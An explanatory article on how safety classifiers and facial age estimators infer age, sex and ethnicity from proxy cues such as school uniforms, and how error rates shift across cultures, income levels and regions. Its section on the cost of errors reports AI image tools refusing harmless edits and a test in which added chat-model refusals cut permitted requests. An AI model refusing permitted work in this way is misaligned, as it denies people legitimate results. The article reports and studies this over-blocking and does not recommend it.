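# How safety classifiers infer age, sex, religion and ethnicity from indirect cues, and how the cues fail across cultures

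## Safety classifiers and proxy cues

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, an image or an account for harm or risk, so that a larger system can block it, restrict it or send it to a person for review. Platforms and AI companies run these models over more material than any staff could check, and many of the rules they enforce depend on facts that a model cannot observe, such as whether someone is under 18. Suppose a 24-year-old woman rents a school-style uniform for a day at a theme park, then asks an image tool to brighten one of her photos. The tool refuses because a classifier has scored the picture as showing a child. The file does not state her age, so the classifier had only her face, her clothes and the background to judge from.

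That example is invented, but a user described a similar case in the Adobe forum thread *Everything bad* (2025). The user complained that Firefly, Adobe's image and video generator, would not make the woman in a portrait smile. Another forum member answered that she looked like a child and that Firefly does not make videos of children. The woman was in her second year of college. The case did not involve a uniform. Firefly gave no reason for the refusal, so the explanation is the forum member's interpretation.

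### From input to action

OpenAI's public moderation model works in the usual way. A developer sends it a text or an image, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, with higher scores meaning more confidence that the category applies. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores about 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The model flags only violence. Many image classifiers compute such scores from an embedding of the picture. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or text so that similar items lie close together.

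A threshold, the score above which a system acts, then turns the number into a yes or a no. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, write the step out for an image *I*, a classifier *C* and a threshold *t*:

*y*(*I*) = 1 if *C*(*I*) > *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The three NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers tested mainly detect nudity and sexual content. Two of them use a threshold of 0.7, so an image that scores 0.71 counts as unsafe and one that scores 0.69 does not, though the two may differ only in lighting.

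Flagging content and deciding what to do with it are separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a different system that chooses whether to delete the post, demote it or pass it to human reviewers. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocks. It also keeps upgrading the model and warns developers that thresholds set for one version may need recalibrating for the next. Several of its categories, including hate, cover only text, so an image sent without text gets a zero for hate whatever it shows.

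Image tools usually chain several checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the request before generation starts, on the uploaded picture, on the picture and request together, and on the finished image. A harmless edit must pass all of them. If three checks each wrongly stopped 2% of harmless edits, and their mistakes never overlapped, about 6% of harmless edits would fail. The mistakes probably do overlap, since the same young-looking face could trigger more than one check. The total would then be lower, but the same people would be stopped repeatedly.

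### Counting the errors

For *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025), Kireev, Meier and colleagues labelled 10,000 images of people by whether a child appears. They set aside 63 on which the two annotators could not agree and ran detectors on the rest. One detector used Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that estimates an age range for each face, and counted an image as showing a child if the midpoint of any face's range was below 18. It caught 61.0% of the images with a child and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the others.

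| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the image | 1,022 | 653 | 1,675 |
| No child in the image | 207 | 8,055 | 8,262 |
| Total | 1,229 | 8,708 | 9,937 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags, which is 207 of 8,262, or 2.5%. "Harmless" here means only that the restriction does not apply, and a restricted case, such as a photo of a child, need not be harmful in itself. The false negative rate is the share of harmful or restricted cases that the classifier misses, which is 653 of 1,675, or 39%. Recall is the share of those same cases that it flags, or 61%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, which is 1,022 of 1,229, or 83%.

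Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the restricted category is among everything the classifier sees. In this dataset it is 17%. If only 1% of pictures showed a child, a detector with the same error rates would catch 61 of the 100 pictures with a child in a stream of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 248 of the other 9,900. Its precision would drop to about 20%, meaning about four out of five flags would be wrong.

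A looser threshold for flagging produces more correct flags and more false positives. When Kireev and colleagues flagged any image in which the bottom of an estimated age range, rather than its midpoint, was below 18, the detector found about 50 more images with children but also wrongly flagged about 215 more images without children.

These rates are all averages, which can hide unfairly high error rates for particular groups. For example, if 500 of the 8,262 images without children showed adults in school-style uniforms and the detector flagged 100 of them, the false positive rate would be 20% for that group and 1.4% for the remaining images, but the published figure would still be 2.5%.

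### Two ways for an attribute to enter

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as age, sex, religion, ethnicity or skin tone, for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Lists of these attributes differ. OpenAI's definition of hate covers race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste, and it classes hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, as harassment. The definition does not list age, although many safety rules openly depend on it.

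A proxy cue is an observable feature that a classifier uses in place of something it cannot observe. For example, a classifier might infer from a school uniform that someone is under 18, or infer ethnicity from a dialect. Classifiers need these cues most when direct evidence is missing. Kireev and colleagues note that most methods for detecting minors in images look for a face and estimate its age, but laws and platform rules generally still apply when no face is visible. To judge a picture of someone's back, a system can use the person's clothes and body, the room and the caption.

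Some safety rules depend directly on a protected attribute. When OpenAI launched image generation in ChatGPT, it barred edits to uploaded photos of realistic-looking children. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the under-18 image classifier it built to enforce the ban. Such a classifier can't ignore age, because the rule requires it to treat a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old differently. Any complaint should therefore be about wrong age estimates and which people get more of them.

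In other cases, the classifier responds to an attribute that the rule never mentions. A ban on nudity applies equally to men and women, but Leu and colleagues found that women's faces were among the pixels that led nudity filters to flag harmless pictures. The filter may correctly identify a face as a woman's, but the face is not evidence of nudity. Text models have a similar problem with the names of groups. In *Omni moderation information for developers*, OpenAI reports that it trained on template sentences whose subject is sometimes a group of people and sometimes an object such as a "black blanket", and that this reduced bias to some degree.

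A classifier can use one attribute because its rule requires it and also be influenced by another through a proxy cue. For example, an under-18 filter has to consider age. If it also treats a uniform as a sign of childhood, it will refuse adults from places where grown students wear uniforms more often than other adults. Nationality then affects the decision, even though the rule gives it no role.

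### Which age, and whose

A person's actual age is set by their date of birth, while their apparent age is what observers would guess, so it depends on the observers. Rules use both. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes a restriction on its video generator, Sora, that covers "kids and young-looking persons", which deliberately includes some adults.

Kireev and colleagues told their annotators to judge apparent age and not to look up who was in the photo, because many jurisdictions include apparent age in the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, and because the same instruction works for drawings and statues, which have no actual age. The choice is sensible for their purpose, but it changes what the table above measures. If the college student from the Adobe thread were in the dataset and both annotators took her for 16, flagging her would count as a true positive, but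 it would be a false positive under a rule about actual minors. An accuracy figure for such a system therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the labels record apparent or actual age.

The same company may estimate both the age of a user and the age of a person in a picture. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has moved users whom it estimates to be under 18 into a version with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The image classifier from 2025 applies instead to whoever is in the uploaded photo, who may be the user, the user's daughter or a stranger. A 45-year-old parent can therefore pass every check on the user and still be refused an edit to a family portrait.

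The two kinds of estimate also differ in how easily people can correct them. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a user whom ChatGPT takes for a teenager can verify their age, and that a checking company may ask for a live selfie or a government ID. A person in a photo usually has no such option. The forum member who defended Firefly remarked that the student would probably have to show ID to buy alcohol. That may well be true, but the ID would let her prove her age to the shop and buy the drink.

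### Culture and the categories that stand in for it

Proxy cues depend on cultural conventions, meaning what people in a group take a garment, gesture or word to mean about the person who wears or uses it. These conventions correlate with country, ethnicity and language but are distinct from all three.

Uniforms are only loosely related to the traits a classifier might infer from them. *Uniform*, a page from the international engineering school at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, asks undergraduates to wear a white shirt with navy or black trousers or a knee-length skirt. The request also covers international programmes, so the wearers need not be Thai or speak Thai. The convention does not hold across the country, or even across the university. The Statesman's *Thailand’s oldest university scraps mandatory uniform for law students* reports that the university's law lecturers agreed to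 let students attend in their own clothes, and Bangkok Post's *The dress code conundrum* reports on student campaigns to make uniforms optional elsewhere.

In South Korea, a school uniform can suggest a different age at a theme park than it does outside a school. The Korea Daily's *[WHY] Behind Koreans’ nostalgic desire to put on a school uniform again* describes adults renting school uniforms for a day out and photographs, including a 28-year-old nurse and a 31-year-old woman who came with her husband. Foreign tourists do it too, and most of the rental shops take bookings in English, Japanese and Chinese. A 17-year-old who had been to a park in her own uniform found the fashion puzzling and said she saw more adults than students in uniform there. If she was right, a uniform at that park was weak evidence that the wearer was an adult, though outside a school on a weekday morning it would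 be strong evidence that the wearer was a minor, so knowing only that the wearer is Korean doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

Researchers still group results by country, language, ethnicity or skin tone, mostly because data on these categories is available. A platform may know which country an account is in, software can detect a language, and annotators can sort faces by shade, but nobody records what a skirt meant to the person wearing it. The resulting groups can combine people from very different cultures. Leu and colleagues compare "lighter" with "darker" skin, and the darker group can include people from Lagos, Chennai and Atlanta. OpenAI reports accuracy gains across forty languages, which may well include English as used in both Glasgow and Singapore. Differences between such groups are real, but they don't show that differing cultural conventions are the cause. A gap by skin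 tone, for example, could just as easily come from how cameras expose dark skin.

### What errors cost

Over-blocking restricts content or people that the rule was not meant to restrict, and under-blocking lets through content or people that it was meant to restrict. Reducing one tends to increase the other. OpenAI tested the effect of letting the chat model refuse image requests, in addition to the image system's other filters. On prompts built from attacks by outside testers, this raised the system's score for avoiding forbidden output from 0.955 to 0.971, but lowered its score for not refusing permitted requests from 0.941 to 0.856. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, the second score was almost unchanged, at 0.993 against 0.996, so the increase in wrongful refusals depended heavily on the type of prompt.

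Over-blocking often harms people in small but personal ways. In *Your AI logic for user guidelines is highly flawed* (sswitze1, 2025), an Adobe customer describes refusals to smooth wrinkled shirts in family portraits. In *GPT 4o Image Generation Feedback for Content Violation Handling*, a ChatGPT subscriber writes that constant violation notices stopped them from making pictures of themselves in different outfits and makeup, which they had been doing partly to explore their identity. Others lose money. According to a complaint in the thread *Nano Banana Pro*, a Google image model's filters push small fashion businesses back to expensive photo shoots. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, adults whom ChatGPT put in teen mode make similar complaints and also worry that getting out of it means giving up some privacy. These accounts come from people with a grievance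 and don't show how common the problem is.

A mistaken flag does far more harm when it leads to an accusation than when the user only loses a picture. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company bans accounts over child sexual abuse material and reports every instance to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports. If no one caught the mistake before that step, an innocent user would be banned and reported.

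Under-blocking can do more harm than over-blocking, often to someone who never used the tool. OECD's *Teen Uses AI Deepfake to Create and Distribute Sexual Exploitation Images* (2026) reports that a teenage student in Incheon, South Korea, made and shared sexual deepfakes of teachers, who testified to lasting trauma. The case shows the harm such images can do, whether or not a filter had a chance to stop them. It also suggests that companies hear more about over-blocking, because a user who is wrongly refused knows at once and can complain the same day, while a person whose picture got past a filter may not find out for months, if at all.

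## How a classifier learns a cue and where it fails

Developers do not need to tell a classifier to look for school uniforms. They collect pictures, label each one "minor" or "adult", and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. For each picture the model produces a score *p* between 0 and 1, and a formula called the loss measures how badly the score fits the label. The most common formula is cross-entropy:

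loss = −ln *p* if the label is "minor", and −ln(1 − *p*) if the label is "adult".

For a picture labelled "minor", a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.3 gives a loss of 1.20. Training changes the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, then repeats this with more pictures. The loss depends only on the score and the label, so any feature that helps predict the label will lower it, even if the feature has nothing to do with age.

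In an invented country, A, 20% of the people in pictures are minors, and 30% of minors and 1% of adults appear in a uniform. A model that ignored the pictures would do best by scoring everyone 0.20, for an average loss of 0.50. A model that could detect uniforms, but nothing about faces or bodies, would score people in uniform 0.88 and everyone else 0.15, reducing its average loss to 0.42.

### Shortcuts

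In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a "shortcut" as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images that always had stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use the position of the shapes instead of their appearance, so it did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when position no longer indicated the shape.

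Larger models do this too. Geirhos and colleagues describe image models that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so identifying the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia fairly well. A uniform could similarly be informative in the places that supplied the training pictures and less so elsewhere.

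A model may also rely on a worse cue because it is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments on artificial datasets with two features, which varied in how well they predicted the label and how easily a network could learn them. The networks relied too much on the easier feature and too little on the more predictive one. The experiments did not involve safety classifiers, but the same could well happen there, because a uniform is a large block of colour, while the difference between a 17-year-old's face and a 20-year-old's is slight.

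Deleting the protected attribute from the data doesn't reliably stop a classifier from inferring it. Amazon built a hiring tool that favoured men. Geirhos and colleagues write that removing applicants' names did not fix this, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

Ordinary testing tends to miss these failures because developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, so a shortcut that works in the first also works in the second. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) compared 27 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured how consistently each model responded to different pictures of the same kind of thing. This consistency predicted accuracy on photographs of households around the world, with a partial rank correlation of about 0.80 after adjustment for ImageNet accuracy.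 Two models with the same ordinary test score can therefore have quite different accuracy on photographs of unfamiliar homes.

### What web captions add

Many image classifiers start from a model already trained on data from the web. CLIP, a widely used example, learned from a huge collection of pictures and their captions. Its training moved each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A developer can then train a small classifier on these embeddings. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do Images Come From?* to check whether pictures really showed objects such as houses and flags. About 500 labelled pictures per object were enough for an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.88. With so few examples, the classifier must rely mostly on the earlier training to distinguish pictures, and a safety classifier built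 this way would inherit the associations learned in that training.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how closely such associations follow the captions. They used models to label the perceived gender of some 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. For each of more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in pictures captioned with the word to how strongly CLIP associates the word with women. In a linear fit, the share of women accounted for roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in the strength of CLIP's association.

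In the same collection, people whom the labelling model classed as Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as expected in pictures whose captions contained crime words, and people it classed as Black about one and a half times as often. Girrbach and colleagues could not establish whether these imbalances carry over into trained models, as the gender imbalances do, because non-white people appeared with too few of the tested words. Their own labels also depended partly on a proxy cue, because the labelling model sometimes inferred gender from clothing when a person was mostly hidden.

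*Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) provides more direct evidence that image-text models associate faces with nationalities. The study gave four models pictures of faces and captions such as "A person from China", and recorded which country's caption matched each face best. One model, BLIP-2, matched 67% of the faces labelled White to the United States and 80% of those labelled Black to the Democratic Republic of Congo, from ten countries offered for each group. A face does not reveal a nationality, so these matches are stereotypes that were in the embeddings before any classifier was built on them.

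The captions come disproportionately from a few places. In three large datasets, Basu and colleagues examined English captions that mentioned a location, covering twenty common things such as houses and flags. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the pictures, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with its GDP. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, so part of the imbalance comes from collecting captions in English.

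### One uniform in three countries

Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone in a uniform is a minor:

P(minor | uniform) = P(uniform | minor) × P(minor) ÷ [P(uniform | minor) × P(minor) + P(uniform | adult) × P(adult)]

For country A this is (0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80), or 0.88. Two more invented countries, B and C, have the same share of minors. In B many adults study or work in uniform, so 10% of adults are pictured in uniform. In C few schools require uniforms, so only 3% of minors are pictured in one. The table shows the results of applying the rule "uniform means minor" to 10,000 people pictured in each country.

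| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors who appear in uniform | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| Adults who appear in uniform | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| P(minor \| uniform) | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Minors found, out of 2,000 | 600 | 600 | 60 |
| Adults wrongly flagged, out of 8,000 | 80 | 800 | 80 |

A classifier that learned this rule in A would wrongly flag ten times as many adults in B and find a tenth as many minors in C. The problem is over-blocking in B and under-blocking in C. Precision is 0.43 in both countries, so checking it alone would not reveal the difference.

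A mixed test set could hide both. If 9,000 of its pictures came from A and 500 each from B and C, the rule would flag 689 people, of whom 573 would be minors. Its precision would be 83%, nearly twice its precision on B or C alone.

Thailand resembles B. The Statesman describes mandatory uniforms as the norm at Thai universities, and Thai PBS World (2024) reports that the country's schools require them too, so both minors and adults wear them. Chulalongkorn University requires uniforms in classes and examinations, but exempts students on courses that admit only graduates. Calculating the real probability for Thailand would require counting how often minors and adults appear in uniform in photographs, and the answer would differ between a family album and a university's website.

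With enough Thai pictures, a good classifier might learn to tell a university uniform from a school one. Chulalongkorn women's uniforms have a pin at chest height and the university's emblem on the buttons and belt buckle. But those details can vanish in a small or blurred photo, and a model that had seen few Thai students would probably not have learned them. In either case, the only uniform cues left are the white shirt and dark skirt.

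Thai PBS World reports that pupils in the United States and Germany choose their own school clothes, while Britain has fairly strict dress codes. The United States and Britain both supply many of the English captions that Basu and colleagues counted, so even the countries best represented in the captions don't share a convention for what schoolchildren wear.

### When the category itself differs

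The cue is common among adults in B and absent among minors in C, but both countries define "minor" as A does. A classifier can also fail where the definition differs. Suppose country D had the same clothing habits as A but applied the rule to everyone under 20. Letting through a 19-year-old would be correct in A but a miss in D. Collecting more pictures from D would not fix this if they were still labeled with a cutoff of 18.

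Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday things in homes around the world, with each family's income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) points out that Dollar Street labels a few kinds of object by their use, so "refrigerators" in poorer homes may be pots that keep things cool. A model that identifies such a pot as a pot is marked wrong. People who label pictures for safety training can similarly disagree about what counts as nudity or hate.

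In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pictures in Dollar Street by function, so that a Western bed, a Nepali charpai and a Malawian straw mat all count as an "object used for sleeping". They used AI models to name the object in each picture, with some manual correction, and found that on average about 38% of the pictures under a topic showed something other than what the topic's name suggested. When they described objects to CLIP by function instead of by name, the gap in its performance between high- and low-income homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points. Some of the apparently poor recognition in poorer homes therefore comes from a mismatch in how objects are defined.

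### Recognition by income and place

Researchers have measured geographic variation in accuracy much more thoroughly for household object recognition than for safety decisions. DeVries and colleagues tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial cloud services, and counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five guesses matched the label. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for objects from homes with household incomes below $50 a month than for those from homes with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 to 20 points lower for objects in Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those in the United States.

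In one of their examples, all six systems labelled a photo of soap in a Nepalese home as food. For soap in a British home, the labels included "sink", "faucet" and "soap dispenser". The systems had probably learned to recognise soap partly by the objects around it in a well-equipped bathroom. If so, the Nepalese photo is like the case of country C, where a genuine example lacks the usual cue. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) breaks such differences down by visual factor. Nappies in low- and high-income homes differed most in colour, shape and texture, while the main differences for toilet paper included the background.

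Those systems are old, and current models have learned from far more pictures. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested how much the extra data helps. They trained models of three sizes on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion web pictures paired with text, keeping computation the same. This table gives the gap in accuracy between income groups on Dollar Street, in percentage points.

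| Model size | 1 billion pictures | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

In the table, the income gap stayed near 30 points throughout and grew slightly for the medium model, which hardly supports Wang and colleagues' view that scale improves such disparities. On GeoDE, another geographically diverse set of object photographs, the gaps between world regions were only about 3 to 5 points and shrank slightly with the largest dataset. This may mean that income matters more than region, but the two collections contain different objects, and Dollar Street's labels have the problem that Nwatu and colleagues found.

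The extra data made the models better at guessing where a picture came from. When Wang and colleagues replaced ten passes over 10 billion pictures with one pass over 100 billion, the medium model's accuracy at this task on Dollar Street rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. This helps the models recognise unfamiliar cultures, but it also means the embedding carries more information about nationality, which a safety classifier could use as a cue. The extra data did not weaken associations between gender and occupation, such as matching men with "manager" rather than "secretary". Filtering for pictures that closely matched their captions, a common way to improve data quality, raised scores on Western-centred tests but lowered them on tests of cultural diversity.

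Other recent models show similar gaps. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that a newer family of image-text models identified about 50 to 55% of objects correctly on Dollar Street and 91 to 95% on GeoDE, with only a slight reduction in the income gap. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) reports that models that answer questions about pictures correctly located 48.8% of photos from developed regions and 41.7% of photos from less developed ones.

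These tests show that the embeddings many classifiers use represent some homes less accurately than others. A classifier that uses a room or an object to judge whether a picture shows a child would start with that inaccuracy. None of the tests measured a safety classifier, so they can't show how often one wrongly blocks a picture from Nepal.

### Whether an accurate cue is a fault

A uniform can be good evidence that someone is under 18, even though it does not cause them to be. The statistical definition of a spurious correlation, in which neither thing causes the other, is therefore little help here. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. Researchers more often objected to a correlation because it failed on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), caused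 harm (80) or was not something a human would use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

The reasons can conflict. The uniform rule works on new pictures from A and fails on pictures from B and C. It passes the test of human judgement because many people would use a uniform to guess someone's age, though a strict reader could call it irrelevant because age doesn't depend on clothes. Bell and Wang observe that no correlation holds under every possible condition, so developers have to decide which conditions matter. For a worldwide service, those include B and C, even if few test pictures come from there.

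A classifier can also do harm by relying on a correlation that is true and stable. Bell and Wang give the example of online abuse, which often targets minority groups. Mentions of these groups are therefore correlated with abuse, but a filter that relies on the correlation will penalise people who mention them innocently.

A cue is most worth keeping when there is little other evidence. If a picture shows someone from behind and the uniform is the only sign of age, a classifier that ignores it in A misses a chance to find 600 of 2,000 minors. Even in B, a uniform raises the probability that the person is a minor from 20% to 43%. But it is a mistake to give the cue the same weight in both places, because a minor is 30 times as likely as an adult to appear in uniform in A and only 3 times as likely in B.

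How much the mistake matters depends on what the system does with the flagged pictures. In B, the rule flags 800 adults along with 600 minors. That may be reasonable for choosing pictures for a human to review, but it is a poor basis for refusing edits automatically. Adjusting the weight by country would reduce the errors in this example, but the system would then treat identical pictures differently because of where they came from. The adjustment also would not help at a South Korean theme park, where both adults and schoolchildren wear uniforms.

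## Estimating a user's age

A service that restricts minors can ask users for their date of birth, but a child can type a false one. Many services therefore ask for a selfie and estimate age from it, or infer age from how someone uses an account. A large public test measures how errors in estimating age from faces differ by sex, age and region of birth.

### From a face to a number

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes four steps. A detector finds the head in the picture, and a second check looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. A model trained on faces of known age then produces an estimate, such as 21.4 years, and the service compares it with a threshold. The model estimates age from appearance alone, so two people who look alike get similar estimates even if one is 16 and the other 20.

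The estimate can also depend on things other than ageing. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who photographs himself every day. The first six algorithms overestimated his age in nearly every picture, typically by about five years. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that either something in his appearance looks old or the algorithms use information from outside the face. In a one-minute video of another man, estimates tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses, so the glasses acted as a proxy for age.

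The usual summary of accuracy is mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the mistake in years:

MAE = (1/*N*) × Σ |actual age − estimated age|

If a model estimates the ages of two 17-year-olds as 14 and 20, its mean absolute error (MAE) is 3 years. The MAE would also be 3 if both estimates were 20, but only then would the model tend to overestimate. The average signed error, which counts underestimates as negative, shows the direction. *VLAgeBench* (Sajib, Morol and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. On one collection of faces, its MAE was 4.9 years and its average signed error was −1.4 years, so its guesses were too young on average.

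Specialised algorithms do better. On the visa photos that NIST has used since 2014, the lowest MAE fell from 4.3 to 3.1 years over a decade. The August 2025 edition of NIST's report covers 33 algorithms, whose MAEs ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years for people aged 18 to 24 in photos taken at immigration offices. Errors were usually larger on poorer pictures. For example, the newest algorithm from Yoti, a British supplier, had an MAE of 2.4 years on police mugshots and 4.3 on webcam pictures from border crossings.

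### Challenge 25

With errors of this size, a service that admitted everyone estimated at 18 or over would admit many 17-year-olds. Services commonly add a buffer to prevent this. Under "Challenge 25", anyone estimated to be under 25 has to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document. A 17-year-old then passes only if the estimate is more than seven years too high.

NIST treats "old enough" as the positive result, so its "false positive" is a minor who passes. For a rule that restricts minors, this is a false negative in the sense used so far. The table shows the trade-off for an algorithm from the German company Cognitec, with a legal limit of 18. The share of minors gives less weight to younger children, and the share of adults counts every age from 18 to 71 equally. The last column shows the calculated results for an estimator that makes no mistakes.

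| Adults must look at least | Minors who pass | Adults sent to a second check | Same, with perfect estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 26.4% | 24.1% |

The buffer causes nearly all the inconvenience. Even a perfect estimator would send every adult aged 18 to 24 to a second check, so better algorithms will help these adults only if services then lower the challenge age.

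### NIST's results by age, sex and region

Older minors are more likely to pass. Cognitec's algorithm put an average of 0.3% of 14-year-olds at 25 or over across both sexes and six regions of birth, compared with 2.7% of 17-year-olds and 12.5% of 20-year-olds. The figures for Yoti's newest algorithm were 1.0%, 6.7% and 24.2%. So a test with many 14-year-olds will make a product look safer than a test with many 17-year-olds.

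Girls aged 14 to 17 passed more often than boys with 30 of the 33 algorithms. The exceptions were one algorithm from Daon and two from Neurotechnology. Yoti's newest algorithm passed 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys.

Region of birth also affects age estimates, and the effect depends on sex and the algorithm. This table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom each of five algorithms estimated to be 25 or over.

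| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, East Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, East Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec 000 | 8% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Regula 000 | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Yoti 003 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog 002 | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% |

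Some of these numbers are rough because few people in some groups were misjudged. Cognitec's 8% for East African girls has a margin of error of 3 percentage points, but even the low end is far above the figure for East European girls. Regula and Innovatrics show a similar pattern, but Dermalog's algorithm most often passed girls from East Europe. These differences suggest that training data or design is at least partly responsible, because all five algorithms should have had more trouble with East African girls if those girls simply looked older than others of the same age. NIST measures only the algorithms' performance, so it can't identify the cause.

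Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and deliberately do not estimate skin tone from the photos. The results therefore can't separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of face shape, lighting or anything else that differs between regions. The results also have no column for the Middle East.

NIST has updated its results several times since. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, average errors and gaps between groups were falling among the newest algorithms by May 2026, and a new version of Cognitec's algorithm had a lower MAE for East African women and girls.

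### How two years become a fivefold difference

A small difference in average estimates can produce a large difference in who passes an age check. Suppose an algorithm overestimates ages by an average of one year in group A and three years in group B. In both groups, individual estimates follow a bell curve around their average, with a standard deviation of three years.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
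| Average estimate for a 17-year-old | 18 | 20 |
| 17-year-olds estimated at 18 or over | 50% | 75% |
| 17-year-olds estimated at 25 or over | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 17-year-olds estimated at 28 or over | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 27-year-olds estimated under 25 | 16% | 4.8% |

At a threshold of 25, minors in group B pass almost five times as often as those in group A. This is because the threshold is seven years above the average estimate for group A but only five years above it for group B, and a bell curve falls quickly towards its edges. Raising the threshold lowers both rates but increases the ratio between them, to about nine to one at 28.

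Among adults, errors are more common in group A. 16% of 27-year-olds in group A have to prove their age, compared with 4.8% in group B, because the algorithm gives group A lower estimates. A single fixed threshold therefore causes more under-blocking in group B and more over-blocking in group A. An MAE averaged over both groups would not show either difference.

### Australia's trial

Before banning under-16s from having social media accounts, the Australian government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which tested commercial age checks and published its final report in 2025. According to the report, suppliers had too little training data on Indigenous people, but the trial found no substantial difference in outcomes for First Nations people. Overall, it found that the systems' performance was broadly consistent across demographic groups.

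In the trial, face estimates were less accurate for people who were not white, and for women and girls close to the age limit. This agrees with NIST's results on sex, and partly with its results on region. But "not white" covers many skin tones and origins, so it is no better than region of birth at isolating the effect of skin tone.

A finding of no substantial difference is also less reliable when few participants were close to the age threshold. If a trial tested 50 people aged 17 from each of two groups, and the true rates at which they wrongly pass were 8% and 2%, the expected number of errors would be four in one group and one in the other. Chance alone could easily produce or hide a difference that small. NIST's photo collections are far larger, but its results don't cover Indigenous Australians as a separate group, so they can't show whether the error rate differs for them.

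### Face estimates for asylum seekers

Overestimating a 17-year-old's age can let a minor buy alcohol or see pornography online, and at a border it can remove a child's legal protection. *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide published on 29 May by the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, explains the ministry's plan to use facial age estimates for asylum seekers who say they are children but have no documents. The ministry is testing the technology in 2026 and intends to use it at the border from 2027.

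Immigration officers currently make the first decision about age from a person's appearance and demeanour. They may treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult only if two officers independently judge that the person very strongly appears to be significantly over 18. In other doubtful cases, they are supposed to treat the person as a child and refer them to a local authority, whose social workers can make a fuller assessment. The age estimate would give officers extra information, but they would still make the decision.

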